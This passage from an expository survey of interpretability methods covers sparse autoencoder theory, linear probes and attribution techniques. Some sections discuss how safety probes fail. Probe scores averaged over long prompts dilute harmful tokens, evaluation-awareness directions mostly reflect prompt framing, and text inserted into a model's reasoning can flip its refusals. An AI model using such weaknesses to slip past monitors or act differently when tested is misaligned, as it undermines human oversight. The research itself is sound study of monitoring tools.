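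SAEs seem to break this rule, because a larger SAE can lose a broad feature that a smaller one had. A theory comparable to Abbe's would have to predict which features an SAE of a given size finds, and whether larger SAEs keep them. Peng and colleagues propose such a theory, in which a feature's frequency determines how large a dictionary must be to include it.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. The network has M features, which they call atoms, and at most K are active on any input. Each activation is exactly the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by a non-negative strength. The directions must also satisfy the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K active entries, which makes each K-sparse code unique.

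Classical results show that such a dictionary is unique among those with the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues' first theorem also covers rivals with other sizes and sparsities, provided that they meet the same kind of condition on their directions and describe every activation exactly:

- No rival can manage with fewer than K active entries.
- A rival with M entries and K active must be the same dictionary.
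- A rival with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K active entries on some input.

To prove that a smaller rival dictionary needs 2K active entries, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the rival entries needed to describe it. Any group of up to 2K atoms needs at least as many rival entries as it has atoms, because the atoms' directions are linearly independent. If the rival never uses 2K entries at once, any group of up to K atoms involves fewer than 2K rival entries. They show that these two facts are enough to give every atom its own rival entry, so the rival has at least M entries and is not smaller.

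The theorem assumes that, for every set of K atoms, there are inputs using only those atoms, with strengths that vary in every direction. Hierarchical features violate this, since no input contains a labrador without a dog. So the uniqueness result doesn't cover the features that cause absorption.

### Which features a given size recovers

The second theorem, the recovery principle, is about dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Peng and colleagues suggest why even these would contain some atoms, using the example of a tree beside a sidewalk. If someone with a very small vocabulary invented one word for both together, they would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk to describe a tree on its own. This vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and its descriptions would be longer.

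The theorem assumes that the designer has set the sparsity to the true K, that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, and that each atom of any pair sometimes appears without the other. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the summed shares of all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. A dictionary with m entries then recovers atom i if

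pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer atoms qualify and the common ones stay. This is the kind of rule that Abbe's theory provides for aperture.

Suppose the i-th most common atom appears on a share of inputs proportional to 1/i². The tail T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the rule covers about the first √(m/C) atoms. If C were 1, the rule would guarantee 64 atoms for a dictionary with 4,096 entries and 362 for one with 131,072.

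In the proof, however, C is far from 1. The central lemma applies only if the average error on inputs with a given set of active atoms is below a certain threshold. With K = 32, that threshold is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which no SAE could reach. The theorem therefore supports an order, common atoms before rare ones, but it does not predict how many latents should persist at any realistic size, so a low count in the experiments couldn't have refuted it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs trained on simulated data recover a much larger share of the atoms. They proved the final versions of the theorems using AI and provide machine-checked proofs in Lean.

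The third theorem extends the recovery principle to families with one parent and two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child. Their directions may still differ from the true ones, because the same activation can be written in more than one way. If "dog" and "labrador" have strengths s and t, then for any number λ,

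s × dog + t × labrador = (s + λt) × dog + t × (labrador − λ × dog).

With s = t = 1 and λ = −1, the "dog" latent has strength 0, which is full absorption. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a child's strength can exceed its parent's. If s is 0.5 and t is 0.9, the same λ would give the "dog" latent a strength of −0.4, but SAE latents cannot be negative. So whether the theorem rules out absorption in a real network depends on how strongly the network represents children compared with their parents, which nobody has measured without using an SAE. In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, absorption became only partial when strengths varied, which supports the general idea.

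### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine can use to find texts with similar meanings. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors. The number of active latents, k, rose with SAE size, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the two largest.

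The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE have matches in all larger ones. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger SAEs. The table also gives results for a new seed and for source SAEs retrained with k fixed at 128.

| Latents in source SAE | Matched in a same-size SAE with a new seed (Gemini) | Matched in every larger SAE (Gemini / Nemotron) | Same, with source retrained at k = 128 |
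|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% / 51% | 43% / 41% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% / 69% | 59% / 64% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% / 39% | 39% / 42% |

Common latents were much more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In the SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. A simpler explanation also fits this result. An SAE sees few examples of a rare pattern, so it may learn that pattern's direction poorly.

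The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across collections. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and usually only about 1% did.

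This is good evidence that SAEs capture something more stable than the main axes of variation. But PCA is easy to beat on stability, because a small change in the data can rotate two of its directions if they carry similar amounts of variance. A sparse method not intended to find true features would have been a harder comparison.

The third prediction is that large SAEs recover parents and children together. Peng and colleagues used categories from three known hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the latent that identified it best on half the data and tested that latent on the other half. Average accuracy at every level of all three hierarchies was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

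Some parent latents disappeared at middle dictionary sizes and then returned. The best latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 latents, 24% in one of 2,048 and 95% in one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms (pet, dog and cat), whose blends they call molecules. With one latent available for the family, an SAE learns a molecule that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on both dogs and cats. With three, it can learn each atom separately.

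### How far the tests support the theory

The return of lost parents is the theory's most distinctive prediction, but size may not be the cause. In the main experiment, the SAEs in which parents returned also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues set k to 128 at every size they retrained, the dip at middle sizes disappeared, so the return of parents is no longer evidence for an effect of size. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, users may be able to avoid much of it without training a huge SAE.

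This also helps reconcile the theory with Dorrell's result that L1 dictionaries keep splitting as they grow. An L1 penalty increases with each active latent, so combining two features always reduces it. TopK training adds no penalty for using another latent within the limit of k. Which result applies therefore depends on the training objective.

In the theorem, K is a property of the network and doesn't change with dictionary size. If 128 were the right value, small SAEs trained with k = 128 should match the larger ones better than those trained with k = 32. But the table shows lower persistence with k = 128 in five of six cases. This may be because a small dictionary contains only a few of the atoms active on each input, so most of the 128 places go to latents that shouldn't be active. The theorem doesn't account for this, and users would need a rule for how k should change with dictionary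 size.

Matches above the 0.7 threshold are unlikely to occur by chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions rarely have a similarity above even 0.1. But a blend of features can also pass the threshold. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so "dog plus labrador" would count as a match for "dog". Latents with similar directions can also behave differently. The 2,048-latent SAE's "a" latent points almost the same way as the one in the largest SAE, yet it doesn't activate on most words beginning with "ab". Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when latents were active, using a correlation of at least 0.7. By that measure, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents at size 4,096 persisted.

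Peng and colleagues do not know the true atoms of either model, so their account of molecules uses latents from the largest SAE as stand-ins. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and they write its direction as a sum of separate latents from the largest SAE. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, treating latents in large SAEs as combinations of latents in smaller ones. Because latents can be decomposed in either direction, a decomposition does not show which dictionary contains the more basic units. The hierarchy tests provide better evidence because their categories come from outside the SAEs, but they do not show that the models use those categories as atoms.

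The tests also provide little direct evidence about language models that generate text, where researchers most often use SAEs. An embedding has to summarise a text, while an activation inside a language model also carries whatever the later layers need to compute the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest such activations as a natural next test. Paulo and Belrose found 30% agreement on a language model, but their figure isn't directly comparable with the seed results in the table because they also required encoder directions to match. Both studies did find that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. The recovery principle allows for this if the added latents are mostly rare, but a test on a language model would still have to show that the common ones stay.

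## What probes and direction measurements establish

An SAE finds features without labels, so someone must work out afterwards what each latent means. Probes avoid this problem because the researcher names the property first. Chanin and colleagues relied on this when they used a probe's "starts with S" direction to find cases an SAE had missed. Unlike SAEs, probes also have a mature theory of when their accuracy will hold on new data. But that theory is about prediction, while researchers usually want to know what the network represents or uses.

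### Two ways to find a direction

To build a linear probe for French, a researcher fits a direction w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w · a + b)

is close to 1 when the activation a comes from a French text and close to 0 otherwise. Here w · a is the activation's reading for the direction w, as in the cat, car and tree example, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The difference-of-means method needs no fitting. It subtracts one average activation from another:

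d = (average activation on French texts) − (average activation on the others).

The score of a new text is then d · a.

If the linear representation hypothesis holds, it is easy to work out what this method returns. Each activation is a sum of feature directions W₁, W₂, …, so

d = Δ₁W₁ + Δ₂W₂ + …

where Δ₁ is how much the average strength of feature 1 differs between the two groups of texts, and so on. Every feature whose average differs ends up in d, whether or not it has anything to do with French.

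Suppose 80% of the French texts are about food, but only 20% of the others are. The French feature has strength 1 when present, the food feature has strength 2, and their directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Then d, the difference between the two groups' averages, is the French direction plus 1.2 times the food direction. A French news story scores 1 along d, and an English recipe scores 2.4. With a threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores, the method classifies 80% of these texts correctly. On a new collection with equal numbers of French and other texts, where language and topic are unrelated, it gets 50%, no better than guessing. A fitted probe could avoid this mistake by putting all its weight on the French direction, but the training data would not favor that solution if all the French texts and none of the others were about food.

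### What learning theory guarantees

Suppose a probe classifies 90% of n fresh examples correctly. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that with probability at least 1 − δ, its long-run accuracy is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of that figure. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and four times as many examples would halve it. The examples must be independent draws from the same source as the future ones, and the researcher must not have used them to fit the probe.

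The proof doesn't refer to neural networks and would hold just as well if the lists of numbers were weather measurements. So the theory explains why a probe's accuracy will recur, but not what in the network produces it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe for refusal could be just as accurate if earlier layers encoded some other concept that influenced both the activations and the refusals. To test whether the network uses the information the probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

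Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes find only the information a network needs for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. In a comparison set of the same size, tense varied. They trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time after the all-past training and 82.4% after the varied training. For the other three networks, the figures differed by at most two percentage points.

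Much of the tense information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on the simplest network fell to about 61%, but it was again the same for both kinds of training. In an artificial task where networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings, a probe could tell whether a string contained an irrelevant letter c that appeared at random. The probe was less accurate when the network's activations had fewer dimensions. All these networks were tiny by today's standards, but this last result gives no reason to expect larger ones to discard more irrelevant information.

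### The information argument

Information theory explains why properties that a network never needed can survive in its activations. The mutual information between a label T and an activation R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase its information about anything else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply this twice to a sentence S and the activations R that a network computes from it:

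1. The activations are a function of the sentence, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S).
2. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence is also a function of the activations, because one could in principle work backwards. So I(T; S) cannot exceed I(T; R).

The two are therefore equal. The assumption in the second step is mild, because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors. However, the proof does not account for rounding in real computers.

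A perfect probe, free to use any rule, would therefore measure how much information the text contains about the label, which is a fact about language. It would give the same result on any network that represents different sentences differently, even one with random weights like the BERT in the dead-salmon experiment.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They estimated it for parts of speech in 11 languages, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 given BERT's activations and to 0.39 given fastText's vectors. BERT showed no gain over fastText in six of the languages, and in Turkish it even appeared to carry 0.13 bits less. It cannot actually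 carry less, because BERT's activation determines the word and hence its fastText vector, so the probe had failed to extract all the information. Real probes therefore measure something about how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of that ease.

### Restricting the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They fix a class V of permitted readers, which are rules for turning an activation into a prediction. The usable information is then

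I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where each term on the right is the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in the class can achieve, first without the activation and then with it. If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class, it can be far less. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries full information about an opponent's plans but almost none that a reader with limited computing power can use. Decrypting the message creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

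Measuring usable information makes a probe's result depend again on what the network computes. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the property is present when they differ. No linear reader can do better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer computes whether the numbers differ and stores the answer in one entry, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. Learning theory also applies to usable information. For linear readers with bounded weights and bounded data, Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N examples is, with high probability, off by at most a constant divided by √N.

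The remaining difficulty is justifying the restriction to linear predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a measure based on linear predictors can be low for a property that the representation encodes in a highly nonlinear form. According to Pimentel and colleagues, many researchers prefer simple probes because they want to know what later parts of the system could easily use. But the later layers of a network are nonlinear, and they might well detect that two numbers differ. The linear class is also too broad, since it includes directions that none of the later weights respond to. Defending it by appeal to the linear representation hypothesis would be partly circular, because the success of linear probes is among the main supports for that hypothesis.

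### Control tasks

Even a restricted probe can memorise. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 used for parts of speech. The word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between real and random accuracy "selectivity". On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they found:

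| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe's extra 0.1 point is weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe can memorise so much. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

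Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table is the best possible way to solve a control task with random tags, and that memorising words is a real part of knowing a language, so it is odd to penalise probes for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on them, which made it look unselective, although other tests had indicated the opposite.

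Control tasks, which use random labels, are still standard advice. They can reveal memorisation, but not whether the probe has learned a different property that usually accompanies the right one. In the French example, a method that mostly detects the topic could do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

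### How probes transfer

Learning theory's guarantee no longer holds when the source of the data changes, so performance on the new data has to be measured. Most studies report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The most encouraging result comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Probes for unsafe requests, trained on four base models, kept working on chat and reasoning models derived from them. The AUROC never fell by more than 0.015, even though the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A direction 35 degrees off still captures 82% of the distance between the two groups (the cosine of 35 degrees), so this is less surprising than the rotation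 suggests. But on a test set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42%, and Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm.

Changing the texts tends to reduce probe performance more. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for the truth of medical statements. They still worked well on new writing styles and specialties, but lost 0.12 AUROC on one new collection of questions and 0.21 on another. Difference-of-means directions did as well as fitted probes. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that graded language learners' proficiency did 37.9% worse on unfamiliar collections, perhaps because they had learned to recognise topics and languages.

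One such failure follows from the probe's formula. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A common type averages its score over all tokens in a prompt. If 50 harmful tokens score 2 each and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.01 in one of 10,000. Probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead handled long prompts better. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in its Gemini models, which suggests that a probe can be a useful detector even if nobody knows exactly what it measures.

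Claims about what a model represents are more fragile. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined difference-of-means directions for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers obtain these directions by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, paired them in all 36 ways, and applied each pair to identical tasks. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. We should expect this from the formula for d, because the two framings in each pair differ in much more than whether they announce a test.

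The choice of framing could also reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger models appeared more aware of being tested with 21 pairs and less aware with 15. Two published studies had disagreed on this point. In Noël's analysis, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The test items were also poorly suited to the question, since a classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. When Noël randomly swapped the labels within prompt pairs, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the scores in one of the published studies. The shares of variance are based on only four models and changed in two other families, although the models' share stayed small. Noël concludes that this measurement provides little evidence about evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

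### When a low score shows nothing

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes low scores that would have been as misleading as the high scores discussed so far. It studies how models decide to refuse requests, and whether the direction for refusal lies among their moral directions. Difference-of-means directions from texts with moral content span a three-dimensional subspace. The instrument projects another direction onto this subspace and divides the projection's length by the original direction's length. A direction inside the subspace scores 1, and one perpendicular to it scores 0.

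Reblitz-Richardson first tried the instrument on directions that should score high. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last token before the model's reply, known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 when held out. That was below 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions drawn to vary in the same way as the activations. The instrument could not distinguish a moral direction from a random one at that position, so a low score for the refusal direction there would not have shown that refusal is separate from morality.

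The explanation lies in how few dimensions the activations effectively use at that token. The participation ratio measures this:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances of the activations along perpendicular axes. If ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one axis has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. At this token it was 14.7. A random direction in a space of n dimensions typically has about √(k/n) of its length in a given k-dimensional subspace, and √(3/14.7) is 0.45. At the tokens of the request itself, the ratio was between 40 and 63, which gives only 0.22 to 0.27. So in the narrow space before the reply, random directions score high and leave little room for a real one to stand out. The calculation also indicates that the moral directions scored about as high as a typical random direction. Reblitz-Richardson describes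 them as scoring lower, but that compares them with the top of the random range.

A small effective dimension is a warning sign but does not guarantee failure. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was even lower (9.4), yet moral directions scored 0.53, above the random limit of 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the comparison with known directions as the deciding test.

The paper reports five other problems from the same research:

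- In Llama-3.1-8B, a single entry holds 32% of the activations' variance. This raised the worry that it distorted every measurement, but it had no such effect at the token before the reply.
- In Qwen2.5-7B, one entry holds 59% of the variance. Random directions therefore nearly all pointed the same way, with a 95th percentile of 0.995 for their cosine similarity, so no real similarity could stand out.
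- An attribution of the refusal signal to separate components of OLMo added up to about three times the true total.
- Text inserted into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could turn compliance into refusal but apparently not the reverse, with 0 successes in 7 attempts. Those attempts had used only requests that the model refused firmly. Stronger text succeeded in 6 of 10.
- Llama and OLMo seemed to differ sharply in how easily their refusals could be reversed. But the measurement came from a layer where Llama had already settled its decision. At an earlier layer, the difference shrank from 1.03 to 0.26.

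All six failures come from one author's research programme on four models, and each appeared in only one or two of those models. The list includes only failures that Reblitz-Richardson caught, so it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Still, each produced a plausible number instead of an error message, and testing on a case with a known answer would not take much work.

### Compared with optics

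A probe comes closest to matching optics on independence, one of the five things optics supplies. Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the network, and its proof doesn't rely on probes. Probes also have errors of known form as long as the source of the data stays the same. If the source changes, users can calculate the error only in special cases, such as the dilution of an average over a long prompt.

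The formula for the difference of means is a forward model, but using it requires a list of the network's features and their average strengths. This list is available for toy models but not for language models. The formula also predicts a type of artifact, in which any feature that differs between the two groups of texts contributes to the direction, but it can't be used to identify those features in advance.

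Linear probes and projection scores have limits of resolution. A linear probe cannot detect a property that depends on whether two numbers differ, and the effective dimension indicates where a projection score will be uninformative. A more serious limit applies to every probe, linear or not. If two networks have identical weights up to the layer under study, their activations at that layer are the same for every input, so no probe there can tell them apart, even if only one of them uses the property afterwards.

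## What attribution methods compute

A probe can detect a property in a network but cannot show whether the network uses it. Attribution methods address use directly by assigning shares of responsibility for the output. Several of them rest on axioms, and mathematicians have proved more about them than about probes or SAEs. Many of these proofs show what users cannot learn from the methods.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

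The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Take a model with one input a and the output

f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the actual input is 2 and the user wants to compare it with 0. The true change in output is 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the only input gets no credit.

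Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and co-authors proposed in 2017, fix this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x:

attribution to input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average gradient for input j along the line.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true change.

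Integrated gradients satisfy an axiom called completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. They also satisfy linearity, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, linearity requires each feature's attribution to depend only on its own function. The plain gradient satisfies linearity but not completeness. Both methods depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions, whatever their weights.

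Completeness gives users a way to check an attribution. An attribution that adds up to three times the true total, as Reblitz-Richardson's did for refusal in OLMo, cannot be a correct division of that total. But the total depends on the baseline. If the user compares a = 2 with a = 1, integrated gradients return 0, because the output is 1 at both.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. It credits each input with the change in output when that input switches, averaged over every possible order. SHAP, a popular version, draws the values of the inputs not yet switched from a set of data. Ten inputs have about 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

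Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two inputs that always make the same contribution get equal shares.
- An input that never changes the output gets nothing.
- If the output is the sum of two games, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Despite this uniqueness, two valid methods can give different attributions for the same function. Suppose f(x, y) = x × y², with the baseline at (0, 0) and the actual input at (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. Changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Integrated gradients give 1/3 to x and 2/3 to y. Both methods are complete and linear, and neither result is an error, because the methods divide the same total by different rules.

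A user might also want to know what removing one input would do, which no division of the total provides. Suppose one spam filter flags messages that contain both "free" and "prize", and another flags messages that contain either. For a message with both words, the Shapley values are 1/2 for each word under both filters, but deleting "free" would clear the message under the first filter and change nothing under the second.

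### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. In their set-up, a user wants to know how the model behaves when one input varies within a distance δ of its current value, and has two rival answers in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The user looks at the attribution and picks an answer, perhaps with the help of a coin. Call the chance of being right when the first answer is true the specificity, and the chance when the second is true the sensitivity, each taken for the worst model that fits the answer. For every complete and linear method,

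specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets exactly 1.

Three functions with f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1 show why. At a = 2, the function a/2 is rising, the function in the first example is flat, and a third function, which climbs to 2 at a = 1 and then comes down, is falling. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in all three cases. The full proof works the same way. One can choose any behaviour for the model near the actual input, then change the function farther away so that its output at the baseline produces any chosen attribution. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because a model that ignores all inputs but one must get the same attribution for that input as a one-input model.

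The proof needs two conditions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, or there is no room to bend the function. A black image, a common baseline for pictures, normally meets this condition. Second, the set of possible models must contain the bent functions. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent any function made of straight pieces.

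The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because they have no bends. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't exempt complete and linear methods, but it does help a user who skips attribution and instead changes the input many times and observes the output. If a function of limited steepness reaches some height, it must stay above zero over a range of inputs, and enough random trials will land in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels that might each change by 5%, about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

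The theorem concerns the worst model in a large set, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for simple functions axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a and a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for the local slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which inputs affected the output and in which direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

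The image results may be too pessimistic, because single pixels are poor units for explaining an image. They are also not direct evidence about words in a large language model. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real case of the misreading, in which researchers studying clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

### Pictures that ignore the later layers

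For an image classifier, the gradient gives a noisy picture of which pixels matter. Researchers got cleaner pictures by changing the rules for passing a signal back through the network. The gradient passes back only through ReLUs that were active during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation, for example, also discards every negative signal on the way back.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and co-authors proposed a test for such pictures. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the picture changed. The last layer decides between the classes, so a picture that explains the decision has to change. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) recounts that the pictures from guided backpropagation stayed the same.

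*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) uses the formula for guided backpropagation to explain why the method reproduces the input image. A convolutional network applies many small filters to each patch of the image. The ReLU keeps only the filters that respond positively to a patch, and these resemble the patch on average. Guided backpropagation adds these filters using only positive weights, so their differences average out and leave the patch. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave noise.

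Nie and colleagues prove that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the user asks about. About a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1 if each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. Small filters are essential because recovering a whole image at once would take far more filters. A network with 70,000 hidden neurons but no local filters produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

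For trained networks, the argument is only approximate. In the image classifier VGG-16, the weights into different neurons of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, so Nie and colleagues infer that all these neurons send back nearly the same picture. The trained filters do remove some patches, such as those without edges, which makes the picture look selective. In one experiment, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby (a fur hat). The gradient picture changed a lot, but the guided one hardly changed.

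Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods fail the randomisation test too, and traced many of the failures to one rule. Under this rule, each neuron passes its score back to the neurons that contributed to it positively, in proportion to their contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its score to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. To explain "cat", start with all the score on the first neuron:

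(1, 0) → (0.6, 0.4) → (0.52, 0.48) → (0.504, 0.496).

To explain "dog", start from (0, 1), and after three layers the scores are (0.496, 0.504). The two explanations are practically the same.

Each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying any starting scores v by this matrix gives c scaled by the number γ · v. The later layers can therefore change the picture's overall scale, which most software adjusts anyway, but not its pattern. The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. Fully connected layers meet this condition, but in convolutional layers the scores mix more slowly across the image.

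DeepLIFT, a method that passes the test, lets positive and negative scores feed into each other. If negative scores prevent the collapse, removing this exchange should make DeepLIFT fail the test. Sixt and colleagues removed it, and DeepLIFT failed. This is much like putting Abbe's mask behind the lens. The theory follows from the procedure, does not depend on what the image shows, and correctly predicts the effect of changing the instrument.

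However, this theory explains only why certain pictures are wrong. Passing the randomisation test rules out one kind of failure, but a method can still fail in other ways. The plain gradient depends on every layer, yet it gives no credit to the only input in the first example.

### Activation patching and its approximation

Attribution to internal components usually starts with activation patching. A researcher runs a language model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information the model uses to choose between them. The measured effect is exact for that component, those prompts and that way of scoring the answer.

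Patching every component separately takes one run of the model for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients. If a component's activation is a in the first run and a′ in the second, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · (gradient of the output at a).

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a straight line. In the first example, going from a = 2 to a = 0 changes the output by −1, but the estimate is 0. Going from a = 0 to a = 2 changes it by 1, but the estimate is 2.

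Taylor's theorem bounds the error when the function is smooth. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is at most

M × |a′ − a|² / 2,

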